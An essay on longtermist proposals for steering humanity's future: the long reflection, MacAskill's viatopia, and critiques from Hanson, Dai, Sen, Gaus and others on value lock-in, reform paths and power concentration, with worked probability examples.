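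MacAskill replies that extinction may be less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another intelligent species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50 per cent, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. Preventing human extinction would then do only about a quarter as much good as people usually assume, provided the other civilisations would be as good as a human one. Anyone who expects them to be worse is comparing the long-run quality of different civilisations, and MacAskill says such a person can hardly refuse to compare, for example, a future dominated by America with one dominated by China.

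A commenter on Hutchinson's post added that saving humanity from extinction this decade affects the distant future only if people don't die out soon afterwards. People who expect humanity to last often do so because they think it will spread through space, too far apart for any single disaster to reach everyone. Those distances could also protect ideas and institutions. These replies make it harder to treat extinction as a special case, but they don't show that anyone can tell which constitution would have good effects in a million years.

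Hanson objects that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can live for centuries, but their values often change completely, and individuals change their minds as they age. Software is immortal in principle, but it "rots", as programmers put it, when the systems around it change. Reloading the original AGI would detect some of this drift. But an original that had learned nothing for 500 years would have to judge successors that knew about technologies, minds and crimes it had never heard of. The successors could not do their job if it rejected everything unfamiliar, but they might persuade it if it let them explain.

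Strong self-modification might also have the opposite effect from the one MacAskill fears. People who could rewrite their desires might choose curiosity and novelty, and each new version of a person might choose something different again. People who had frozen their beliefs could fall behind those who could still adapt. However, some people might make a belief permanent and be unable to undo it. If someone modified herself once a year, with a 1 per cent chance each time of making some belief permanent, she would have a 95 per cent chance of having at least one permanent belief after 300 years. A society of people who kept changing themselves could therefore slowly fill with people whose beliefs were fixed, unless something, such as competition, removed those with fixed beliefs faster than they appeared.

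Enforcement could also fail in more ordinary ways. The engineers might not succeed in giving the AGI the goal they intended, and would then have given power to a system that enforced something else. Even an obedient AGI might follow the text so literally that society worked as badly as a factory during a work-to-rule strike. An AGI that understood the constitution's purpose ought to avoid that, but it would need a great deal of discretion. A radio signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so guardians in distant systems would have to settle new questions by themselves and might settle them differently. Hanson also expects any civilisation from Earth to meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years, but that would not help people living under a bad constitution before then.

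Hanson's most practical objection is to MacAskill's proposal that humanity hold off from irreversible choices while it works out its values. This would probably require a central power that could stop others from making such choices, and Hanson thinks that such a power is one of the most likely causes of permanent lock-in. In the example of the two targets, a treaty that reduced the risk of a takeover from 30 to 10 per cent was well worth the loss of 5 in value. If the body enforcing the treaty had a 20 per cent chance of seizing control, the total risk would return to 30 per cent, and the expected value of waiting would fall to about 50. The society would have done better to toss a coin at the start and commit to one of its targets.

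## The long reflection and viatopia

The proposal that Hanson criticised, in which humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible, is called the *long reflection*. MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord have promoted it, and in January 2026 MacAskill proposed a broader idea, *viatopia*. Both are meant to help a society reach an excellent future, though MacAskill and Ord don't think anybody can yet say what that future looks like.

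### Ord's three phases

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three phases, which *What is existential security* sets out. People first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low. In the second phase, the long reflection, they decide what they want to do with the future, and in the third they carry out that decision.

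Security comes first because even small risks add up. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. If it stayed that high, humanity would have about one chance in 80 million of lasting another 10,000 years. A risk of only 0.1 per cent a century would come to nearly 10 per cent over 10,000 years and near certainty over a million.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes two interviews in which MacAskill described the reflection. He imagined perhaps ten billion people, far more intelligent and better informed than anyone today, debating for 10,000 years what is really valuable. They might fix problems such as poverty during that time, but they would put off settling other stars. He pointed out that people have often been very confident of abominable moral beliefs. Aristotle, for example, thought about ethics harder than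 almost anybody and still defended slavery. The delay would also be short compared with what might follow. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is equivalent to about seven hours in an eighty-year life.

MacAskill wanted people in the meantime to commit only to things that would help on almost any moral view, such as more knowledge and a greater ability to empathise. Artificial intelligence could supply arguments, but people would judge them. He thought it would be reckless to tell an obedient machine to work out what is right and do it. If people still disagreed at the end, they could compromise, with one part of civilisation pursuing art and ordinary flourishing and another pursuing pure bliss.

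Ord imagines a less organised process. In a discussion below Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he describes the reflection as a continuation of the messy moral progress that people have made over three thousand years through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society. He is wary of giving it a formal structure because that might trap people in a mistake. He thinks it should ideally take thousands of years, and calculates that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing much of what it might do with the universe.

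### Whether people mainly need time

Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, thinks the word "reflection" suggests that people's main problem is a lack of time to think. He thinks it is worse that they are bad at philosophy without realising it, are easy to manipulate, and compete for status while hardly ever admitting it. He would therefore rather speak of a long self-correction, which might fail. His main hope is that people have made moral progress over a very long time without understanding how. If so, he thinks they should protect the conditions in which it happened, which is much the same attitude Burke had to old institutions.

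Ord agreed with most of this and said he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He and Dai disagree somewhat about the order of events. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure while people still have these flaws, because they might end the process early out of overconfidence. Ord would deal with the current emergencies first. He expects any traps in the later process to develop slowly enough for people to notice them.

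Another commenter worried that the outcome of reflection depends on the path taken. Someone who sets out to learn everything relevant to ethics has to read world history, Western philosophy and Eastern philosophy in some order, and whatever they read first will affect what they make of the rest. Two people could follow the same method and end up bitterly opposed. If societies reflect in this way too, early accidents could matter as much as the first few balls in Pólya's urn. The commenter suggested not pushing any set of values too far, and starting with changes that nearly everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. The commenter also suggested ruling out futures that people in 2026 would hate, but admitted that earlier civilisations with such a rule might have required wives to obey their husbands for ever.

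Ord and MacAskill now seem to differ over when the reflection should happen. Ord pictured it taking place before anybody built superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at everything, because building it is one of the risks humanity could put off. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of MacAskill's viatopia essay, suggests that superintelligence could make the reflection quite short. Stefan Torges replies, in a later essay published by Forethought, that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming". This distinction matters if moral progress needs more than arguments. A million fast thinkers might get through all the arguments about property in a week, but a child raised under new property laws would still take about twenty years to grow up.

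### Soares on handing over the future

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached a related view because he fears that AI will kill everyone. He thinks a small group may one day have to stop others from building it, and that this group should make the world safe and then leave humanity's future to some process that lets people grow wiser. It should not make its own moral opinions permanent, or those of any company, nation or generation. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent.

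Critics objected that no such process is neutral, because somebody has to decide who takes part, what they hear and how they settle disagreements, and each of these decisions reflects somebody's values. That is true, but some decisions leave the outcome far more open than others. Choosing to have twelve jurors, for example, influences a verdict much less than writing it does. Soares's defenders expect that people will agree, after enough thought, that slavery is wrong, and that they won't need to agree about ice cream because everyone can choose their own flavour. Many questions fall between these two cases, such as how many people to create.

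An open future may also include terrible things. One reader of Soares's argument said he would most dread being offered a button that would end all suffering but make his own idea of a good life permanent. He cared about leaving people free, but he knew that some might use their freedom to torture others.

Lukas Gloor, who writes about how to prevent suffering, had already criticised people who leave such problems to wiser descendants. In an essay that MichaelA quotes at length, he argues that careful and compassionate descendants would avoid most of the bad outcomes anyway, so the main danger is that such people never gain control. For example, suppose they have a 20 per cent chance of controlling the future, and that a future full of suffering would follow 1 per cent of the time under them and 20 per cent of the time under anybody else. The total risk is then 16.2 per cent. Giving the careful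 people perfect judgement would lower it by only 0.2 percentage points, while raising their chance of control to 40 per cent would lower it by 3.8 points. Gloor still thinks that keeping options open has some value, since even careful people can learn things that change their minds.

### Hanson's case against the long reflection

Hanson's *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) argues that irreversible change is much more common than Ord and MacAskill seem to assume. Millions of people make small choices that influence one another, and within a few decades the results become too hard to undo. For example, the world's railways came to depend on the width of Newcastle's coal tramways without anyone deciding that they should. Hanson thinks that only a world government could prevent all such changes for centuries, and that it would have to be far more intrusive than one that merely prevented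 nuclear war.

People would also get used to the reflection. After a few centuries of debate in an unchanging society, many might think such a society was ideal. If ending the debate required a broad consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever. If ten groups each had a veto and an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing to move on, all ten would agree about 35 per cent of the time. With a hundred groups, all would agree about once in 38,000 attempts.

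Stocker had raised similar doubts in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. In passages that Hanson quotes, he asks whether people could remove the threats to their survival without making the momentous, irreversible decisions that the reflection is meant to postpone. He also asks why people who had managed to philosophise together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry, *Long reflection*, concludes from such conflicts that it may not make sense to treat security and reflection as separate, successive stages.

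Ord says that Hanson is attacking a straw man. Neither Ord nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading humanity across the galaxy, until people had good reason to think them safe. In his book, Ord also preferred the fewest binding international rules that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

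This answers the complaint about a frozen society better than the complaint about power. Even a short list of bans would have to bind every country capable of breaking them. A ban on superintelligence with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any century would have about a 40 per cent chance of failing within 5,000 years, and one failure might end the reflection. Whoever enforced the bans would also have to decide which new inventions counted as radical.

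### What a viatopia is

MacAskill's newer proposal, viatopia, doesn't depend on a long pause. A viatopia is a halfway stage that only has to put people in a good position to reach a near-best future. Forethought explains the word as meaning "by way of this place". People can work toward a viatopia without knowing which future is best, just as teenagers who don't know what to do with their lives can still see that a good education will help.

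MacAskill rejects utopianism partly because he thinks its record is poor, even apart from the atrocities committed in its name. Writers since Plato have confidently described perfect societies that later readers found appalling, and he expects the same to happen to any ideal chosen now. He sees much merit in Popper's piecemeal reform, but doubts that it could guide people through the arrival of superintelligence. For example, governments might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to allow time to build better institutions. He fears that tackling only the most urgent problem each time would bring quick successes but damage the long-term future.

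In a footnote, he defines viatopia more exactly as a society whose *expected value* (the average value of its possible futures, weighted by their probability) is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. In the table below, the best feasible future is worth 1, common-sense utopia 0.4, extinction 0 and a dystopia −1.

| Society | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia | Expected value |
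|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Risky | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Reckless | 60% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0.40 |

Only the risky society is a viatopia, despite its 40 per cent chance of dying out, even though everyone in the contented society will be happy and free for as long as civilisation lasts. MacAskill can hardly intend the risky society as a model, since he also wants a very low risk of catastrophe. The definition depends on which gambles a person would accept, so someone who finds this ranking absurd should probably value common-sense utopia at more than 0.4.

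The definition accommodates people who care about how a society reaches its goals, because MacAskill counts a society's whole history as part of its outcome. A person could therefore hold that a future was not near-best if a dictator had seized power to bring it about, even if he ruled kindly afterwards.

MacAskill adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls to describe what a viatopia would need. Rawls used *primary goods*, such as income and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want, to compare how well off citizens were without favouring any of their plans of life. MacAskill looks for things that would similarly help a whole society, whatever future its members were aiming for. He lists material abundance, scientific and technological ability, the ability to avoid war and other wasteful competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of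 catastrophe.

He adds some conditions that would help people choose well. They should keep many futures possible, reflect on their values, and debate in ways that favour better arguments. They should make decisions in ways that give people as much of what they value as possible, and their society should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He offers all this only as an illustration.

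The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia. MacAskill says that the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" could also count as one. In it, many communities each pursue their own ideal, anyone may leave a community, and no community may impose its ideal on the others. MacAskill once suggested something similar, hoping that the best societies would gradually attract the most people. Such a world would need someone to ensure that people really could leave, and young children would still have to live wherever their parents chose.

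### Whether the next step needs an ideal

The economist Amartya Sen doubts that people need to know what the best society would be to improve their own. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he points out that nobody has to know that Everest is the highest mountain to compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley. The campaigners against slavery only had to see that slavery was intolerable, and did not think that abolition would make the world perfectly just.

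Sen adds that knowing the ideal might not help. A person who prefers red wine to white may dislike a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is. Similarly, a society that copied most of an ideal could be worse than one that copied none of it.

The philosopher A. John Simmons replied in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that a small improvement can lead people away from a larger one. Climbers who want to reach the highest summit may have to come back down if they first go up a lower peak, so they need to know which summit is highest and which routes lead there. Heyrick similarly objected that gradual emancipation would get the public used to slavery.

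In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus described the dispute as a question about the shape of a landscape. It resembles Alexander's hills, except that height represents how just a society is, and similar societies are close together. Here is a very small landscape, with six arrangements in a row:

| Arrangement | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 40 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 70 | 95 |

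A reformer who starts at A and accepts only improvements will move to B and stop, because C is worse. Reaching F requires passing through C and D. If each arrangement lasts one generation, a society that leaves B loses 5 points in the first generation and 10 in the second, compared with staying. It gains 15 at E, which makes up the losses, and 40 in every generation after that. Over a long enough period the change is obviously worthwhile, but the people who live under C and D bear the losses, and many of them will die before anyone reaches F.

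The calculation also assumes that people at B know F's score. Gaus thinks they know much less about distant societies than about nearby ones, because they have never lived under anything like the distant ones. Even honest estimates will therefore tend to be too high for the society that looks best. If reformers study twenty distant arrangements that would each really score 55, and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of the twenty will appear to score about 92 on average. A reported 95 may therefore be a real summit or just the largest of many errors. Gaus's title refers to people who pass up clear improvements nearby to pursue an ideal like this.

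Who is right depends on how rugged the landscape is. If it has only one peak, Sen is right, since people can reach the top by making one improvement after another. If the scores of neighbouring societies are unrelated, knowing where the ideal is hardly helps, because a society very close to it could be terrible. Simmons's advice is most useful in between, where the landscape has several peaks but the ground near a high one is usually fairly high. Real societies can also change in more than one direction, so there may be a way round a valley. China's two prices for steel, for example, let the economy change without first making the buyers of cheap steel worse off.

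Gaus's own answer was an open society, in which people with different ideals live under common rules and explore different parts of the landscape. Each group can notice possibilities that others have missed. But the groups also disagree about which parts of the landscape are better, so one group may be horrified by what another considers a welcome discovery.

Viatopia makes most sense as advice about exploring. The advice to people at B would be to learn more about the landscape, save enough to survive a bad generation, and avoid destroying the routes out, rather than to march towards F. Simon, a commenter on MacAskill's essay, asked when this advice would ever differ from piecemeal reform, whose supporters also want wealth and safety.

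Suppose that people at B, which is worth 55, could move sideways to a new arrangement worth 60. The move would lower their chance of eventually reaching F, which is worth 95, from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. If they stay where they are when they don't reach F, the expected value of remaining at B is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 55, or 67, and the expected value of moving is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 60, or 63.5. A reformer who looked only at the next step would move, while MacAskill would stay at B. His advice depends on the two probabilities, though, and people at B would have trouble estimating them for the same reason they have trouble estimating the height of F.

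### Values already on the list

David Mathers, another commenter, asked why people who have been so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's comparison with education partly answers this, since parents can often tell that a school is good without knowing their child's future career. But parents can look at a school's former pupils, whereas nobody has seen a society go through a viatopia.

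The list also favours some ways of life over others. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods were more useful for some plans of life than for others. Wealth and liberty help someone pursuing private goals, but they may do little for someone who thinks a good life is possible only in a close community with shared beliefs. Societies differ in the same way. A monastic order may regard abundance as a temptation, and the Amish turn down many machines because they value what the machines would disrupt. MacAskill could answer that a rich society can still let such groups live simply. That would help groups that want to be left alone, but not people who believe the whole of society should live simply.

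Dai sees a deeper problem with MacAskill's hope that better arguments will win. People disagree about which arguments are better, and Dai thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well. He would want a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough for everyone to accept. That may be too much to ask, since courts and scientific journals reject many bad arguments even though people still argue about what counts as evidence. But these institutions may not do as well with questions about the purpose of civilisation.

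Two of the conditions are also in tension. A viatopia should keep many futures possible, but its own institutions should be hard to overturn, which makes any mistake in them hard to correct.

Keeping options open can also postpone things that people need urgently. Ord lists improving human biology among the steps that might be irreversible. Suppose researchers discover how to stop ageing, but a reflecting society delays the treatment for a century because the treatment could keep tyrants in power indefinitely. About 60 million people now die each year, most of them from diseases of old age. At that rate, around six billion people would die during the delay. The society might have a good reason to wait, but it would have to count those deaths before calling the delay cautious. It might do better to release the treatment and limit how long anyone could hold office.

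### Leaving it to the market

Simon proposed a simpler viatopia, in which governments would prevent anyone from monopolising superintelligence, tax activities that harm others, and otherwise let markets decide. He argued that economists have shown that markets maximise social welfare when they are free of monopolies and untaxed harms, and that nobody would have to choose a destination in advance.

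Ord replied that this is a common misunderstanding. According to the first of the two theorems Simon relied on, such a market reaches a point where nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Ord pointed out that a world in which one person lives splendidly and eight billion are miserable can meet that condition. According to the second theorem, a market can reach the best outcome if the government first transfers wealth between people in the right way. The transfer may contribute most to that outcome. Simon agreed that redistribution was important but still thought existing methods of taxing and redistributing were a better starting point than completely new institutions.

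His plan also needs answers to many of the moral questions he hoped to leave open. To tax harm, a government has to decide what counts as harm and how bad it is. A tax on factory farming could be zero or ruinous, depending on how much the suffering of chickens matters. Digital minds might be customers, workers or property, and the market would produce a very different society in each case.

### Who governs in the meantime

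Mathers also noticed that MacAskill's list omits the concentration of wealth or power. A month later, MacAskill told Rob Wiblin in an interview that viatopia raises the questions of how widely people should share power and who should have it. He strongly favoured spreading it. Some people who worry about extinction would prefer a single strong authority to guide humanity through the danger, and he did not consider this view insane. But he thinks any one ruler would probably have the wrong values and, with nobody to answer to, would be unlikely to improve them.

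In the same month as the viatopia essay, MacAskill published several pieces with Forethought on how countries might build advanced AI together. Some readers thought such a project would lead straight to the seizure of power he warns about. MacAskill admitted to Wiblin that there was "a huge tension". He thinks the likely alternative is a project run by the United States alone, which he considers more dangerous because any one democracy could become authoritarian. If five democracies each had an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be about 1 in 3,000. A war or an economic collapse could affect several at once, so the real figure would be higher. Still, each country would have a reason to insist that their shared AI must not help any leader stage a coup.

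MacAskill compares this kind of agreement to the convention that wrote the United States constitution, because it would set a method of deliberating and leave room for experiments. The convention included no women or enslaved people, and those making a future agreement might also leave some groups out.

A later paper with Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor deals with another item on the list, decisions that give people more of what they value. Many people care a little about ending poverty, but not enough to spend much of their own money on it. Suppose that a thousand groups each have one unit to spend. A group gets a value of 1 from spending its unit on itself, and 0.01 from every unit that anybody spends on the poor. No group will give on its own. If all agree to give, each loses 1 and gains 1,000 × 0.01, or 10. A binding agreement would serve their own values far better than a thousand separate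 decisions, but someone would have to enforce it, as with a tax.

In March 2026 MacAskill and Davidson turned to the character of AI systems. MacAskill told Wiblin that these systems might encourage people to think about their values and the effects of their actions on others, without promoting a particular moral view. Many people already ask AI for political and personal advice, so its character could influence how a whole society reflects. A handful of people at a few companies currently decide what that character should be.

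### Winning political support

Most voters have never thought about the best possible future, and few would give something up so that humanity could spend thousands of years on philosophy. Supporters of viatopia hope it will be easier to win support for. They argue that most people are satisfied once they have enough, so a society made rich by AI could easily give them more than they expect while slowing the most dangerous technologies. They also expect some sympathy from AI companies, whose leaders often talk about benefiting all humanity, and from governments that already want their citizens to be safe and prosperous.

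Companies and countries also compete. Managers who want everyone to benefit may still believe their company has to win the race first, and a country that slows down alone may fall behind. Political support at home would therefore have to come with an international agreement and a way to enforce it.

Tristan Katz, commenting on MacAskill's essay, feared that an attractive picture of life after superintelligence could make people more willing to build it. He thought the priority should be to delay superintelligence until it was safe, and that any hopeful description should say so. Another commenter replied that people find it easier to act when they have a goal, and that a warning about nuclear weapons would have had less effect if somebody was going to build them anyway.

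Some supporters advise campaigners to talk about health, security and steady improvement, and not to mention the distant future. That might win more votes, but people who had voted for cheap energy and better medicine could fairly complain if they later learned they had also voted to keep their descendants on Earth for a thousand years.
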